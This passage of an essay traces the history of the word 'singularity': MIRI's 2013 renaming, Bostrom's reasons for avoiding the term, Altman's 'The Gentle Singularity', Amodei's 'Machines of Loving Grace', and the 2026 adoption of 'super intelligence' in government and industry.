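Most people knew the institute through the Singularity Summit, a conference it first held at Stanford University in May 2006. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the event regularly drew more than 800 people. Its speakers included Ray Kurzweil, but also sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. The same page says *TIME* covered the 2010 Summit in a front-page article. The cover of that issue, from February 2011, read "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal".

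So an institute that feared extinction was advertising itself with a word that the public connected with Kurzweil and eternal life. Even journalists who knew the subject confused the institute's views with Kurzweil's. John Horgan, who had written the sceptical piece on the singularity for *IEEE Spectrum*, recalls in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

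On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012), which Kurzweil had co-founded, announced that it had bought the Summit. According to 33rd Square, the purchase included the rights to the name "Singularity Institute", and the university had taken over a news site called Singularity Hub days earlier. According to the institute's newsletter, the institute had agreed to change its name to reduce confusion between the two brands. It put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for a team that would work on friendly AI. Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, told supporters that after twelve years mainly spent building a movement, it was time to say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research."

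The new name followed on 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013), as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute now called itself, gave several reasons for it besides the agreement with the university:

- Its market research suggested that researchers could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan".
- An organisation's work can change, so its name should be general, like that of the Santa Fe Institute.
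- The name was easy to spell and pronounce.
- It suited the shift towards technical research.

The institute's explanation of its new name doesn't mention religion. The closest word is "partisan", which a researcher might use for any name that commits its staff to a disputed forecast. Timelines Wiki says the new name distanced the institute from broader discussion of the singularity. That was probably one effect, but the institute didn't give it as a reason, and it had sold its old name anyway. Still, it was free to choose the new name, and it picked one that a university department could have used.

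In *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, a LessWrong thread about the name change, one commenter preferred the new name because "Singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning".

MIRI also said that its mission was unchanged. The mission had not changed since the Singularity Institute's 2011 strategic plan, which already aimed to ensure that advanced machine intelligence benefits society, but it had changed since 2001, when the purpose was to implement the singularity. Michael Anissimov, the media director, who had done much of the public advocacy, left the same month.

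By then the audience had also changed. In 2000 Yudkowsky was trying to win over programmers and rich technologists, and the word "singularity" excited some of them. In 2013 the institute wanted to hire mathematicians, who would have to explain to their colleagues where they worked. Newer organisations with similar worries also avoided the word, including Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which started in 2012, and the Future of Life Institute, which started in 2014.

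### Bostrom's "unholy" word

Nick Bostrom, unlike MIRI, did mention the term's religious associations. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he avoids the word "singularity" because people have used it in many different senses and it has acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of these meanings and connotations don't matter to his argument, so he prefers more precise terms. The one idea he keeps from the old discussion is the intelligence explosion.

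Bostrom's first reason for avoiding the word "singularity", that people confuse its different senses, is the one Yudkowsky had given in 2007. His second is that the word may make readers think of Kurzweil, immortality and a predicted date, and judge the book accordingly. Bostrom knew these associations first-hand, having co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. The New Yorker profile *The Philosopher of Doomsday* describes the movement he had joined as "fractious" and "quasi-utopian".

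Bostrom also includes some growth curves but doesn't base his case on them. He cites Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy took 224,000 years to double among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones. The last step made growth about 144 times faster (909 ÷ 6.3), and another step of that size would cut the doubling time to about 16 days. Kurzweil would have treated this pattern as a law, but Bostrom says he doesn't place much weight on it and that there are stronger reasons to take machine intelligence seriously.

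Bostrom's *Superintelligence* avoids the word "singularity" but still makes sweeping claims about the future. He calculates that if the universe holds no other civilisations, at least 10⁵⁸ human lives could one day exist as computer simulations. He represents the happiness of each life as a single teardrop of joy and works out how often the tears of these "souls" could fill the oceans. Critics who see religious imagery in writing about the singularity could cite this passage as an example.

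### What went and what stayed

By 2014 the institute and Bostrom had kept about half of the picture that Yudkowsky drew in 2000.

| Part of the picture | Yudkowsky in 2000 | MIRI and Bostrom, 2012–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | An AI redesigns itself until it surpasses people | Kept |
| One decisive transition | A single powerful mind prevents later catastrophes | Kept, but the first such mind might itself be the catastrophe |
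| Immense stakes | All intelligent life in the solar system | Kept, and enlarged to the reachable universe |
| A date | 2010, preferably 2005 | Dropped |
| Personal immortality | An end to death for everyone | No longer a promise |
| A welcome | The sooner the better | Replaced by a warning |

The three parts that stayed are the ones needed to argue that AI could be dangerous. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, an institute paper by Muehlhauser and Helm, uses them to argue that a self-improving AI could become too powerful for anyone to stop, so the result could be disastrous if its goals differ from ours. This argument does not depend on when the AI arrives or whether anybody lives forever.

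The institute abandoned its predicted date on principle, telling supporters in its December 2012 newsletter that nobody can confidently say whether human-level AI is near or far off. It based this on Armstrong and Sotala's study of past predictions. The newsletter now includes a note that an error in the dataset affects the study's findings. The error weakens the evidence that experts predict no better than amateurs. The case for uncertainty doesn't depend on the study, though, because Yudkowsky's own deadline of 2010 had already passed.

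Immortality became less prominent but didn't disappear. Near the end of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom observes, without endorsing haste, that people who care mainly about those now alive have a reason to hurry the development of superintelligence, because almost everyone alive today will otherwise be dead within a century.

Émile Torres thinks the change was mostly in presentation. Torres (2025), in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, reviews a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, and accuses them of hiding a transhumanist agenda behind concern about AI safety. Torres also lists Yudkowsky's failed predictions, including one from 1996 that the singularity would come in 2021. Torres is right that the transhumanist hope survived, but "hiding" is unfair to Yudkowsky, who has argued publicly for decades that people should be able to live as long as they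 like. The change also went well beyond presentation, since Yudkowsky once wanted to reach superintelligence by 2005 and now wants governments to stop anyone from building it.

The comparison with religion also continued after the institute changed its name. Horgan's article, which uses the new name, introduces Yudkowsky straight after the geneticist Francis Collins, "who believes Jesus rose from the dead".

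### Altman brings the word back

The people who run the leading AI companies have been more willing to use the word "singularity" than the people who warn about them. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted a six-word story online: "near the singularity; unclear which side." In June he published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity".

Altman opens "The Gentle Singularity" by claiming that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He then predicts AI systems that can have new insights in 2026, and perhaps robots that can do tasks in the physical world in 2027. Vinge's event horizon is the point beyond which such predictions fail, so Altman is mixing conflicting ideas of the singularity, as Yudkowsky complained people were doing in 2007. Later, Altman describes the singularity as one smooth exponential curve, which is Kurzweil's view, and sees a "larval" form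 of AI improving itself, which is Good's idea.

The essay seems mainly meant to reassure people. Altman says that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes, and that wonders will quickly become routine. He predicts that intelligence and energy will become wildly abundant and that some people will choose to "plug in" to computers. But he says researchers must first solve the problem of making AI systems do what people really want over the long term, and then superintelligence must become cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country controls too much of it.

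Altman again presents the singularity as welcome and gives rough dates, as in the picture of 2000, but he makes the transition less decisive. It involves no rapture, and most people hardly notice it. He doesn't explain why he chose a word that MIRI had found awkward, but he had less need to worry about seeming odd, because hundreds of millions of people were using his company's chatbot and investors already took him seriously. He also had something to gain from making the singularity sound gentle, because a frightened public might ask for the kind of halt that Yudkowsky wants.

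### Amodei on prophets

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, objects to religious language but makes larger promises than Altman does. His essay "Machines of Loving Grace" came out in October 2024, a year before the article about Kurzweil with the same title. He writes that he has usually talked about risks instead of benefits partly because he dislikes hearing company leaders describe the world after AI as if they were each "a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thinks it is dangerous to see practical technological goals in essentially religious terms. He also complains about the "sci-fi" tone of people who discuss uploaded minds, and he prefers the phrase "powerful AI" to "AGI". He uses "the Singularity" for a view he rejects, that a superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days. He argues that experiments take time, cells grow at their own speed, and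 laws and habits change slowly.

Amodei expects that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. This would be a tenfold acceleration, compared with two-hundredfold for Kurzweil's 20,000 years of progress in one century. The possible results he lists include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, ending most cancer, and doubling the human lifespan to about 150. He suggests that medicine might then advance fast enough for most people alive today to live as long as they want.

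Amodei argues that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75, so another doubling, to 150, would be in line with the trend. But much of the earlier gain came from preventing childhood deaths and can't be repeated. Another doubling would require slowing ageing itself. Amodei acknowledges that this would need different methods and says only that a change of that size has happened before.

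Amodei can reject the prophet's role and still predict a cure for cancer without contradiction, because he offers a forecast and says where he might be wrong. He also puts uploading outside his ten-year period, though he thinks it is almost certainly possible in principle. Still, in his essay's section on health, he includes living as long as one wants among his projections. This is the hope that the rapture joke was about, and MIRI had left it out of its mission. In January 2026, in "The Adolescence of Technology", he made the same objection to people who think about AI risk in a quasi-religious way.

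### "Super intelligence" in Washington

AI companies now use "superintelligence", the word Bostrom chose for its precision, as a brand. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called his new company Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Opponents of building superintelligence also use the word. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing it until there is scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it.

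Governments followed on 29 September 2026, when Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development" (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These rules are for companies that exist now, and would make sense even if no machine ever exceeded the best human minds in anything. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean roughly what "advanced AI" meant a few years earlier.

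The term has not been accepted everywhere. Four days before the accord, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (Axios, September 2026). According to the American account, both governments had agreed to the term. But China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement, as reported in "China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation" (The Express Tribune, September 2026).
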